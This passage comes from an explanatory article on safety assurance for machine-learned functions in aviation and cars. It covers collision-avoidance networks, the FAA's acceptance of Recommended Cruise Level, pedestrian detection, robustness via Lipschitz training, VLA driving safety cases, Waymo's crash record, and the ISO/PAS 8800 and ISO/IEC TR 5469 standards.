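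Both hybrid designs are also much smaller than the full function. In HCAS, each aircraft flies at exactly 200 feet per second, while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots, about five times as fast. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full-size ACAS Xu would have more than a billion states in each part of its table, compared with 54,000 for HCAS. They present their results as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for a certified product.

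### Did the function need a learned component?

Christensen and colleagues compare the memory use of their hybrid systems with a table of more than 4 gigabytes, but that table is for full ACAS Xu and contains scores. A list of the correct advisories for the same grid points is a fairer comparison. At one byte per grid point, that list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, while the hybrid systems take 4.8 MiB and 223 MiB.

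Christensen and colleagues say a more compact format for the exceptions could reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. But VCAS has only nine advisories, so the plain list could use half a byte per grid point, which would shrink it to about 17 MiB. At this scale, the network adds a verification problem without saving memory. A list for full ACAS Xu would be too large for current aircraft computers, so it still needs some form of compression.

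Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables without learning, using binary decision diagrams, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. When several branches continue in the same way, the diagram stores the continuation only once. This saves a lot of space because large regions of the table have the same advisory.

The original tables take 944 megabytes each, and the diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. Boniol and colleagues checked the generated program against every table entry and found no differences. On small embedded computers, the program took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, while the networks took between 70 and 500. The diagrams do not store scores, so they cannot yet handle several aircraft at once. The networks still have an advantage for functions that need the scores.

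An engineer with a complete reference table should therefore try exact compression before training a network. This option doesn't exist for tyre noise. So the functions with the strongest safety arguments may be the ones that least need machine learning.

### What has an authority accepted?

None of the ACAS Xu studies reports an approval. Damour and colleagues prepared a 120-element assurance case to show how a manufacturer could argue for one. The 2022 paper *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* develops the reasoning further, but bases it on a standard that was still in preparation.

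A simpler function has got further with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The equipment maker Collins Aerospace developed Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests a good altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a low-risk function for this first trial. It has Design Assurance Level (DAL) D, which is near the bottom of the aviation scale. The scale runs in the opposite direction from the automotive one, with DAL A the strictest.

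Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its purpose and the conditions in which it may operate. It also explained how it had collected the data and trained the network, and supplied test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence can satisfy the existing regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved Issue Paper, SP06883WI-Q.

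An Issue Paper sets out how an applicant may show compliance when the existing guidance does not fit. This one covers the neural-network version of Recommended Cruise Level under several of the FAA's equipment standards. It does not itself approve any equipment or extend to other learned functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project shows machine learning can be certified under existing processes. That conclusion claims somewhat more than an agreed method shows, and one of the three, Cofer, works for Collins. They do not publish the network's inputs, its error rate or the number of tests, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the FAA was.

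The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had also received applications. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of that year, so the Collins function may not be the only one.

The table compares these functions with the tyre-noise classifier.

| Function | Inputs | Effect of a dangerous error | Main evidence | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
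| Tyre-noise classifier | Sound features and driving context | Dry-road settings on a road that is not dry (ASIL B) | Domain analysis, study of the algorithm, tests without published error rates | None reported |
| ACAS Xu networks with fallback | Three, with the other inputs fixed | Wrong turn near another aircraft | Formal check of 304,000 boxes, table entries where the proof failed | None; research design |
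| HCAS and VCAS with fallback | Three and four per network | Wrong turn, climb or descent near another aircraft | Comparison at all 38.6 million grid points | None; research design |
| Recommended Cruise Level | Not published | Poor altitude suggestion, which the pilot can reject (DAL D) | Description of the network, data and training; test results | FAA accepted the method for showing compliance |

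Authorities have accepted only one method, so it is too early to say which features persuade them. Recommended Cruise Level has two obvious advantages. The pilot makes the final decision, and the developers can presumably run the slower algorithm to find the correct answer for as many test cases as they need. ACAS Xu has the second advantage but not the first, since an error in a collision warning can kill people within seconds.

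The tyre-noise classifier has neither advantage. It can fall back on its safe state, but it has to determine from the sound alone when to do so. In the aircraft systems, a comparison with the table establishes in advance when to fall back.

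## What goes wrong when the function is more complex?

The argument for the tyre-noise classifier depends on five properties of the function. Engineers can list most of the road conditions that affect the sound, define the correct answer, inspect the learned prototype, calculate how much a sound must change to change the answer, and fall back on "not dry" when in doubt. A camera-based pedestrian detector has few of these properties, and a system that learns the whole driving task has even fewer.

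### Listing what a camera can see

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues at Bosch and the University of York worked through a narrow version of the camera problem in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020). They imagined a self-driving car that must stop if somebody is on a pedestrian crossing. The car operates only in the UK and in daylight, and they assumed that people cross only at crossings. A stereo camera takes 30 images per second, and a neural network draws a box around each pedestrian.

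Five of the 17 numbered requirements for this function serve the same purpose as the tyre-noise domain model. They say the training data must include a "sufficient range" of weather and lighting, of pedestrians, of distances, of partly hidden people, and of equipment failures such as a scratched lens. None of the five contains a numerical value. An engineer can list every tyre size because manufacturers produce a finite number of them, but nobody can list everything people might wear or carry.

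Even without figures in the requirements, Gauerhof and colleagues could use them to find serious gaps in JAAD, a public collection of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. JAAD contains no British crossings, and its pictures of crossings come from only five locations, mostly from one. It also lacks fog, people running and people with umbrellas. Most of the pedestrians are close to the car, although the function has to recognise them from 50 metres away. They concluded that a public data set of this kind was not enough for their function.

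More filming would fill the known gaps but, as with tyre noise, could not show that there are no others. Street scenes also change. For example, electric scooters were rare when many older driving videos were made.

### What counts as a correct answer?

A dry road can be defined physically, as one with nothing between it and the tyre, but "pedestrian" has no comparable definition. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* lists an incomplete understanding of what constitutes a pedestrian among the weak points of such a safety argument. A person in a wheelchair should count and a poster of a person should not, but somebody sitting on a suitcase at the kerb is a less clear case. People who label training images have to decide such cases one by one, and they may disagree.

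The correct answer also has to be good enough for the car that uses it. Gauerhof and colleagues therefore added three performance requirements:

- The network must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away.
- It should miss a pedestrian in no more than one of five images.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.

They justified the first figure by assuming that a car at 60 km/h loses 20 km/h per second when it brakes comfortably, and needs about 50 metres to stop. At that constant rate, it would stop in 25 metres, so the requirement is more cautious than its justification and leaves 1.5 seconds at full speed to detect the person and decide to brake.

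The second figure depends on the next component in the car, which ignores changes that last a single image. A test engineer would need to know whether "one of five" applies to every run of five images or is only an average. If it applies to every run, the network can never miss a person twice in a row. If it is an average, the six misses allowed among the 30 images in a second could all come in a row, and the car would travel 3.3 metres without detecting the person.

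Gauerhof and colleagues then measured how often their trained network missed pedestrians in JAAD. The table gives the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over several detector settings, from those that report few detections to those that report many.

| Height of pedestrian in the image | Fully visible | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 47% | 54% | 62% |
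| 75–100 pixels | 20% | 29% | 36% |
| 100–200 pixels | 8% | 16% | 26% |
| 200–400 pixels | 7% | 13% | 19% |

The top row matters most for this function. If the car's camera has a 50-degree field of view across 1,280 pixels, an adult 50 metres away is about 48 pixels tall. The network would have to decide at that distance, where people appear slightly smaller than in the worst row of the table.

The team could not test the one-in-five requirement, because that takes a complete processing chain. A rough calculation suggests that the network was probably far from meeting it. If it missed small pedestrians 47 per cent of the time and the misses were independent, only 23 per cent of five-image runs would contain at most one miss. At a miss rate of 8 per cent, 95 per cent of runs would pass. Neither figure is a prediction, because real misses tend to come in groups.

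The breakdown by weather shows why such tables shouldn't be read too literally. The network missed 39 per cent of small pedestrians in snow, a smaller share than in the whole collection, but snow probably doesn't help a detector. It lay only on the ground in these videos, and the snowy scenes may have been easier for other reasons. Herd and Burton (2024) add in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* that common metrics tend to overestimate a model's performance when developers report them as single numbers without a range.

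The correct answer is even harder to define for a system that learns to drive end to end, from camera images straight to steering and speed. A car can safely pass a cyclist at a distance of 1.5 or 2 metres, now or five seconds later. Developers can compare the system's path with a human driver's, but a very different path may be just as safe, while one that differs by half a metre may kill somebody. The system also does not have to produce an intermediate result, such as the label "pedestrian", that a tester could check.

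### A complete case for a very small world

If real streets are too varied for engineers to complete the safety argument, they can restrict the conditions in which the system operates. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) does this for a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, is deliberately minimal. The software and the full safety case are available under an open-source licence, so outsiders can examine far more of this case than of the tyre-noise one.

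SMIRK finds pedestrians with YOLO, a widely used neural network for detecting objects. YOLO divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, predicts boxes that may contain an object, giving each box a confidence score and a class. Neighbouring cells often detect the same object, so the program then deletes boxes that overlap too much. It measures overlap by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

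Borg and colleagues followed the York method AMLAS, which requires 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. They report that the safety case was large even for this tiny domain. They also drew three lessons that apply well beyond the simulator.

One problem is that synthetic images are weakest as negative examples, the pictures without a pedestrian. A simulated person can look fairly realistic, but the simulator contains only the bins, bushes and shadows that somebody has modelled. A detector that never mistakes any of these for a person could still mistake something else for one on its first real street.

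Another problem is that the scores for object detection are hard to interpret, so the team needs training to read them. Suppose the network draws a box of the right size but 10 pixels too far to the left. If the true box is 80 pixels wide, the overlap score is 70/90, or 0.78. If it is 20 pixels wide, because the person is far away, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. With the common limit of 0.5, the tester would count the second result as two errors, a missed person and a false detection, although the car would have braked for somebody who was really there. Deleting overlapping boxes can cause the opposite problem, because the box around a child in front of an adult may be removed as a supposed duplicate.

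The last lesson concerns the formula that ranks candidate models. Suppose model A misses 2 per cent of pedestrians and brakes needlessly once in 1,000 km, while model B misses 1 per cent and brakes needlessly five times. If the formula counts one percentage point of misses as equal to two needless brakings, A ranks higher; if it counts it as equal to ten, B does. Borg and colleagues warn that the whole project team has to agree on this trade-off, because setting it is a safety decision, even though it may look like a technical detail.

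SMIRK also checks at run time for inputs unlike its training data. That check is easier to evaluate in a simulator, where the developers control what appears. *Addressing uncertainty* explains that on a real road, if engineers cannot define which inputs are unusual, they cannot measure how well a detector finds them.

Borg and colleagues tested the complete braking system as well as the network, because many dangerous failures do not show up when testers examine images alone. Their assurance case supports the claim that engineers can complete all the steps for a deep network, but it applies only to the simulated domain. Finding out whether the result holds on a real road would require new data, new tests and a larger domain.

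### Why a deep network voids the margin

YOLO has no prototypes for an expert to inspect. Engineers can add some by combining a deep network with the prototype method from the tyre-noise classifier. The network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and the classifier compares that list with the lists for a few typical examples. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) built such classifiers in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* and kept the prototypes as images so people can still look at them.

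Experts learn less from looking at the prototypes than they do with a simpler function. An expert can confirm that a prototype shows a dog, but the classifier measures the distance between the prototype and an input only after the network has processed both images. That distance may not match how similar the images look to the expert.

The margin has the same problem. The geometry of the prototypes gives a distance *e* by which the list of numbers can change without changing the answer, but in a car the important quantity is how far the image can change. Suppose that, near a given image, the network never magnifies a change by more than a factor *L*, called a Lipschitz constant. An image change smaller than *e*/*L* then moves the list by less than *e*, so the answer stays the same.

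With a margin of 0.6, the safe image change depends entirely on *L*:

| Largest magnification *L* | Safe change in the image, *e*/*L* |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 0.01 |
| Unknown | Unknown |

A camera image might have 1,280 by 960 pixels, each with one brightness value from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by one of the usual 255 steps, which no human would notice, changes the image by a distance of about 4.3. To guarantee the same answer despite this change, the engineers would have to show that *L* is below 0.14.

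Multiplying every output of the network by 0.1 would reduce *L* from 3 to 0.3 and the margin from 0.6 to 0.06, so the safe change would still be 0.2.

Finding *L* is the hard part. Multiplying together the largest magnification of each layer gives a simple upper bound, but for ten layers that can each double a change, that bound is already 1,024. The true value may be far lower, because the change that one layer magnifies most is rarely the one that the next layer magnifies most. Calculating the exact value is hard in general even for two-layer networks, and it quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. The exact methods that verified the small collision-avoidance networks do not scale to large image networks.

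Khan and colleagues instead tried to keep *L* small during training. They made a slightly noisy copy of each training image and penalised the network if the two lists of numbers were too far apart. Their target for *L* was 0.032, and they tested the method on three image collections.

| Images | Noisy copies that exceeded the limit | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
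| Handwritten digits | 25% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 95% | 79.2% | 76.5% |
| Larger photographs (Imagenette) | 55% | 76.4% | 67.2% |

So the network often broke the limit even on the samples used to enforce it. A penalty ten times as strong reduced violations on the larger photographs to 13 per cent, but accuracy fell to 31 per cent.

Sampling can also miss the worst case. Suppose a network for digit images with 784 pixels magnifies changes tenfold in one direction and hardly at all in the others. Only about 1/28 of a random change lies in that direction, so an estimate from noisy copies would typically be about 0.3, while the true *L* is 10. An attacker would look for that direction, and some combination of glare and dirt on the lens might produce it by chance.

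For these reasons, Khan and colleagues describe the robustness they measured as empirical and do not claim a guarantee. The penalty greatly improved robustness on the digits. When an attack could change each pixel by up to a fifth of the range from black to white, the penalised prototype classifier still got about 53 per cent right, while the accuracy of every model without the penalty fell almost to zero. On CIFAR-10, a different attack needed the same average change, 0.194, to fool the classifier with or without the penalty.

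Such tests can easily overstate a model's robustness. In an early experiment, the team accidentally included the training penalty in the quantity that the attack was meant to increase, which made the model look much more robust than it was. They also cite a re-examination of 49 published defences, in which stronger attacks lowered the reported accuracy of all but one defence, and lowered it by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. A safety case that relies on attack tests therefore needs to state which attacks the testers tried.

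### When neither error is harmless

When a tyre-noise classifier is uncertain, it can report "not dry" without endangering anyone. A pedestrian detector has no such safe default. The car may hit a person at full speed if the detector misses them, or brake hard in front of other traffic if it detects someone who is not there.

Suppose two cars are driving at 60 km/h, 20 metres apart, and the first brakes at 8 m/s² for a shadow. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, covering 25 metres in that time, and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first, which has already stopped, at about 32 km/h.

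Gauerhof and colleagues acknowledge that a requirement not to stop unnecessarily could follow from the safety analysis, but they left it out of their example. They also treated everyone within a metre of the crossing as about to cross, which they admit may cause needless stops. A complete argument would have to limit both needless stops and failures to stop when necessary.

That makes it harder to combine several readings. The tyre-noise system requires all its readings to agree before it reports "dry", so each extra reading moves the result in the safe direction. Suppose instead that a camera and a radar each miss 5 per cent of pedestrians and each raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent.

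| Rule for braking | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports a person | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Brake only if both report a person | 9.75% | 0.01% |

Neither combined rule improves both figures. Waiting for several images in a row can reduce brief false alarms, but five images at 30 per second take a sixth of a second, during which the car travels almost 3 metres.

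When a person is driving, an emergency-braking system that stays passive when it is unsure leaves them about as safe as in a car without it, as with Wet Mode. Its developers can therefore accept more misses to keep false alarms very rare, but developers of a driverless car cannot, because there is no driver to brake when the system misses a hazard.

Even a driverless car's usual fallback, stopping at the side of the road, can injure somebody. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over, which would have been sensible after many other collisions, and dragged her about six metres.

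### When passengers can give instructions

Some experimental systems handle the whole driving task with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions and a written explanation. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes argument templates for these systems and applies them to SimLingo, a camera-only model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

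Yu and colleagues focus on the hazard that a passenger may ask for something dangerous, which older systems did not have. They use one GSN template to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions and a second to argue that it accepts safe ones. Both templates divide the claim by driving situation. For SimLingo, the researchers list nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, U-turns, overtaking and reversing.

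Yu and colleagues also had to extend the hazard analysis. The conventional procedure examines only what can go wrong, so it gives no basis for arguing that a system should obey an instruction. They added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the passenger asks for something reasonable in a given situation.

The two templates at least rule out refusing every instruction as a solution. Refusal can be dangerous, for instance if a passenger shouts "stop" because a child has run into the road. The paper gives a weaker reason for accepting safe instructions, which is that the car must reach its destination without collecting too many of the simulator's penalty points. An argument about public roads would need a reason based on harm.

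Dividing the argument by manoeuvre makes it easier to read, but the possible inputs still can't all be listed. The instruction "reverse" is safe in an empty car park but can be deadly if a toddler is behind the car, so the system can sort instructions correctly only if it perceives the scene correctly. Each branch of the template therefore depends on the same perception problem as the crossing. People can also phrase a request in countless ways, and "follow that taxi" fits several of the nine situations.

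A model can brake for the wrong reason and still produce the sentence "I am slowing down for a pedestrian". The written explanations may therefore reassure passengers without replacing the inspectable prototype. To test an explanation, testers would need to change the scene, for example by removing the pedestrian, and check whether the sentence and the braking change together.

Yu and colleagues do not report how often SimLingo obeys a dangerous instruction. They present the templates as a first step and leave ambiguous or malicious instructions, conflicts between camera and text, and handling uncertainty for later work.

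### Complexity as a matter of degree

*Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* (Burton and Herd, 2023) suggests treating complexity as three continuous scales: the task and its environment, the observations used to train and test the model, and the model itself. A function can be simple on one scale and complex on another, so the examples do not divide neatly into simple functions that engineers can assure and complex ones that they cannot. The following placement of the examples on these scales is a rough judgement.

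| Function | Task and environment | Observations | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre-noise classifier | Two answers, mostly listable conditions | Recordings, with some doubt about which roads were dry | One dry prototype and a threshold |
| Collision-avoidance networks | Fixed set of numerical inputs | Correct advisory known at every grid point | Small neural networks |
| SMIRK | One task in a minimal simulated world | Synthetic images | Deep network |
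| Pedestrians at real crossings | One task in an open street | Hand-labelled videos from few places | Deep network |
| SimLingo | Whole driving task and free language | Simulated routes | Large model for images, text and actions |

The argument for the collision-avoidance networks was stronger because their observations are almost perfect, which makes up for a model that is harder to read than a prototype. Pedestrian detection at real crossings is not simple on any scale, so it is among the functions that *Addressing uncertainty* considers beyond current methods.

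Simplifying the model does not always help. The same paper explains that a model too simple for its task misses important relationships, as the single dry prototype did with unusual asphalt, while an overly complex one may fit irrelevant noise. Nobody has found a readable model with a few prototypes that reliably recognises pedestrians in raw images.

Engineers can often simplify the task instead. *Addressing uncertainty* suggests requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that nobody has to define "pedestrian". The car would then also brake for cardboard boxes, and it would lose information that helps predict where a person will walk. The paper also suggests restricting the conditions of use at first and relaxing the restrictions as field observations reduce the uncertainty.

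The three scales have no units, which limits their use in settling disputes. Two engineers can agree that street scenes are more complex than tyre noise and still disagree about whether a delivery robot on a fenced industrial site is simple enough. *Addressing uncertainty* itself lists better measures of task complexity as future work.

### Driverless taxis already carry passengers

The strongest objection to all this is that driverless cars with deep networks already operate on public roads. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, describes a safety argument that covers the whole service and does not depend on proving anything about a single network. The argument addresses hazards from the vehicle's architecture, driving behaviour and daily operation, and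 sets criteria that the service must meet before it may run without a driver. The paper explains the method but does not publish the complete evidence.

The road record is more persuasive. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. They found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo has since reported on more than 100 million miles. The company chose the comparison and employs the researchers, but it must report crashes to the US road-safety agency, so outsiders can check part of the data.

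Differences this large are strong evidence that a system containing deep networks can injure fewer people than human drivers do, at least on the roads where Waymo operates. They are also evidence against concluding that such systems must be dangerous because the margin is missing or the environment can't be fully listed.

A record of 56.7 million miles supports weaker conclusions about deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is below the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as that average would have a 54 per cent chance of driving 56.7 million miles without a death.

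The road record also doesn't show how reliable each component is. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and they drive only in areas that the company has mapped and approved. Suppose the cameras and the lidar miss pedestrians independently, and the car as a whole misses one in 1,000. The cameras might miss 1 per cent and the lidar 10 per cent, or the other way round. A manufacturer that put the same camera network into a car without lidar would get a miss rate of either 1 or 10 per cent, and could not tell from Waymo's record which to expect.

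That may not matter much for a company that operates the whole service. It can keep all the sensors, watch every car, and withdraw the fleet from a street or a city when something goes wrong. This resembles the gradual relaxation of limits that *Addressing uncertainty* recommends. A supplier that sells a pedestrian detector to several carmakers has none of these controls and would need much more evidence about the detector itself.

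A good average can also hide a repeated mistake. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past school buses stopped with their warning lights on. Such encounters are too rare to change an injury rate over tens of millions of miles, but the cars were likely to repeat the error wherever the same situation arose. It took reports from the streets to find the error. The fix produced a new software version, and the earlier miles are only indirect evidence that this version is safe.

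## What do standards and laws now require?

Burton and colleagues ended their 2021 paper by asking the people who write safety standards to provide criteria for selecting training data and judging its coverage, guidance on quantitative performance targets, and measures that differ by type of algorithm. They also wanted the guidance to cover functions outside automated driving.

The car industry now has a document that covers learned safety functions and discusses data at length, but each project team must still work out how much data is enough and how many errors are tolerable. The aviation standard was still unpublished in October 2026. From January 2027, European law will require an outside assessor for certain learned safety components in machines, though not in ordinary cars.

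### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full International Standard. Like other ISO documents, ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, whatever the AI method or vehicle function. It covers an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO 21448 does not, because ISO 21448 deals with functions that need a correct picture of the situation around the car. The tyre-noise classifier senses the road, and Burton and colleagues could adapt ISO 21448 to it, but before ISO/PAS 8800 there was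 no guidance on functional insufficiencies for a learned component deep inside the powertrain.

ISO concedes that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. It therefore concentrates on principles for an assurance argument that each project writes for itself. In 2021, Burton and colleagues turned to an assurance case because the standards gave them too little guidance. ISO/PAS 8800 now makes such an argument a normal part of development and includes an example structure in an annex.

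*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the lifecycle, in which developers begin with the assurance argument and the safety requirements for the AI system, then manage the data and develop the model, and return to earlier steps as they learn more. They derive the requirements from sources that include the safety requirements the vehicle design places on the AI system, the definition of its possible inputs, and functional insufficiencies found in operation. For the tyre-noise classifier, these sources would include the ban on reporting a wet road as dry, the domain model, and any false dry found in customers' cars.

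ISO 26262 still applies to much of the system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a learned component that estimates how much charge remains in a car's battery. It says the developers should first decide which parts ISO 26262 covers unchanged and which need the additions in ISO/PAS 8800. In the tyre-noise system, the microphones, processor and data transmission would probably stay under ISO 26262, while the prototype, threshold and context polynomial would need the additions.

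The guidance also applies after release, covering the collection of field data, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and renewed approval after retraining. A manufacturer that followed it would have to keep reviewing the tyre-noise case after the car went on sale.

### How far does it meet the 2021 requests?

| Request | What ISO/PAS 8800 offers | What the project still has to decide |
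|---|---|---|
| Criteria for training-data coverage | A lifecycle for datasets, including a safety analysis | How many recordings of each condition are enough |
| Quantitative performance targets | Guidance on metrics, thresholds and the role of targets in the argument | Which error rate is tolerable, and why |
| Measures that differ by algorithm | Principles for established kinds of machine learning and examples of measures | Which measures suit the chosen algorithm |

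The clause on data is the most direct response to the paper. It divides the life of a dataset into seven activities, which might look like this for recordings of tyre noise:

1. **Safety analysis:** the team works out how a flaw in the data could cause a false dry, for instance if worn tyres are missing.
2. **Requirements:** it demands recordings of worn tyres on damp asphalt from a stated number of separate journeys.
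3. **Design:** it chooses the cars, tyres and routes, and an independent way to establish whether the road is dry.
4. **Implementation:** it makes and labels the recordings.
5. **Verification:** it checks that the recordings meet the requirements.
6. **Validation:** it checks that the dataset suits the real use of the function.
7. **Maintenance:** it adds recordings when a new type of tyre reaches the market.

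Verification and validation can give different results. Suppose the requirements call for 200 journeys on worn summer tyres and the team has recorded 200. Verification succeeds, but validation should fail if a third of customers drive on winter tyres all year.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists completeness and independence among the properties that ISO/PAS 8800 expects of a dataset, and recommends tracing every dataset requirement to a safety requirement. Independence would rule out cutting one journey into overlapping pieces and dividing them between training and testing. The paper also warns that developers now change their datasets so quickly that it is hard to keep the safety evaluation current.

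None of this gives a general figure for coverage, and a standard for all vehicle functions probably could not, because the number of journeys a team needs depends on the tolerated error rate and on how much road conditions vary.

ISO/PAS 8800 is weaker on performance targets. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that it assumes developers have already translated the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates and assigned one to the AI component. Developers are supposed to do this under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but the paper argues that those standards do not achieve this for Level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves but can ask a human to take over.

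The tyre-noise team would face a milder version of the same problem. ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to build and test a component for a given error rate but leaves the hazard and risk analysis to the other standards, so the team would still have to calculate the tolerable rate of false dry. That calculation is manageable for a function with one dangerous kind of error, but there is no agreed way to do it for a self-driving car with dozens of learned components that can compensate for each other's mistakes.

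On the third request, ISO describes the document as covering the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning, but not the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. The document lists possible measures but has no rule that a prototype classifier needs different evidence from a deep network.

### The revision that has just begun

ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision since 10 February 2026. The plan is now to replace it with a series of full International Standards instead of the two-part specification originally planned, and ISO registered the first two projects on 7 October 2026.

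Part 1 of ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will contain definitions and concepts. Part 2 will set general requirements for every AI technology and application, which later parts can refine for specific methods such as machine learning. This is closer to what Burton and colleagues asked for, although dividing the standard by method may prove too coarse. The tyre-noise classifier and a model that drives a car from camera images both use machine learning, so a single part on machine learning would have to distinguish between such different uses.

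ISO projects commonly take two or three years after registration, so carmakers will probably use the 2024 document until at least 2028.

Two related reports may help sooner; work on both began on 2 June 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* addresses the measurement problem, and its *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* should show how the existing guidance works in practice. Both are planned as technical reports, which give information and examples but set no requirements. A worked example with real error rates would still be valuable, since the 2021 paper could not include one.

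### Where does the tyre-noise classifier fit in ISO/IEC TR 5469?

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), which covers all industries, comes closer to sorting learned functions by how hard they are to assure. It is also a technical report, published in January 2024, when the established functional safety standards either did not deal with AI or, in some cases, expressly prohibited it.

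The report classifies each use of AI on two scales. The usage level depends on the AI's role. The examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, which can make automated decisions with it | A classifier whose answer changes the chassis settings |
| A2 | Part of such a system, but without automated decisions | A learned diagnostic that reports a suspected microphone fault |
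| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A learned tool that helps write conventional braking software |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A learned tool that helps write the software for a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to influence it indirectly | A route planner that affects how often the car meets wet roads |
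| D | Outside the safety function and reliably separated from it | Music recommendations on an isolated processor |

With its ASIL B requirement, the tyre-noise classifier belongs at level A1 because the chassis control acts on its output without confirmation from the driver. The earlier QM version is harder to place, but level C seems to fit. Although tight limits kept its errors from doing much harm, a wrong output could still make the stability control intervene slightly more often. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Loosening the limits, which raised the grade from QM to ASIL B, would therefore also move the classifier from level C to A1.

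The other scale is the technology class, which depends on how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties that safety requires:

- In Class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary properties.
- In Class III, nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

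The tyre-noise classifier fits Class II better than Class I. The case for Class I is that a reviewer can read the few lines of code that make the final decision by comparing a distance with a threshold. But the position of the prototype comes from recordings, so no review of the code can establish whether a damp road with worn tyres lies inside the threshold. ISO/IEC also notes that compatibility with safety requirements is easiest to show when a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the output. Acoustics explains why wet roads sound different, but no complete theory describes how every tyre sounds on every damp surface. Burton and colleagues also said that they needed statistical evidence beyond what ISO 26262 proposes for software.

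According to ISO/PAS 8800, a component's class depends on the complexity of the problem as well as the algorithm. A small neural network that engineers have compared with a reference table at every possible input might come close to Class I, while a similar network that recognises pedestrians could be in Class II or even III. Considering both factors is arguably more useful than the 2021 distinction by algorithm. However, ISO/PAS 8800 does not explicitly use the classes or usage levels, so a carmaker that follows it does not have to classify its components this way.

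For each Class II component, the developers choose the properties it must have, then look for methods and acceptance criteria to show that it has them. Again there are no universal figures, so two teams could both place a component in Class II and choose very different amounts of testing.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this advice into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as setting requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI used as a development tool. Engineers are supposed to use it with their industry's functional safety standard. The British standards body BSI says the series covers all types of AI and adds details on machine learning.

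ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples of application, is still in preparation. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. At that stage the experts still have to address the comments, and the text may change.

### Has aviation published its standard?

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been working on a joint document since 2019 but have not finished it. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target. That date has passed, and *WG-114*, the web page of EUROCAE's working group, lists the document as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting material and worked use cases should follow by the end of June 2027.

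The delay is not surprising. SAE's first ballot brought in about 1,800 comments, and the presentation already scheduled a second ballot for March 2026.

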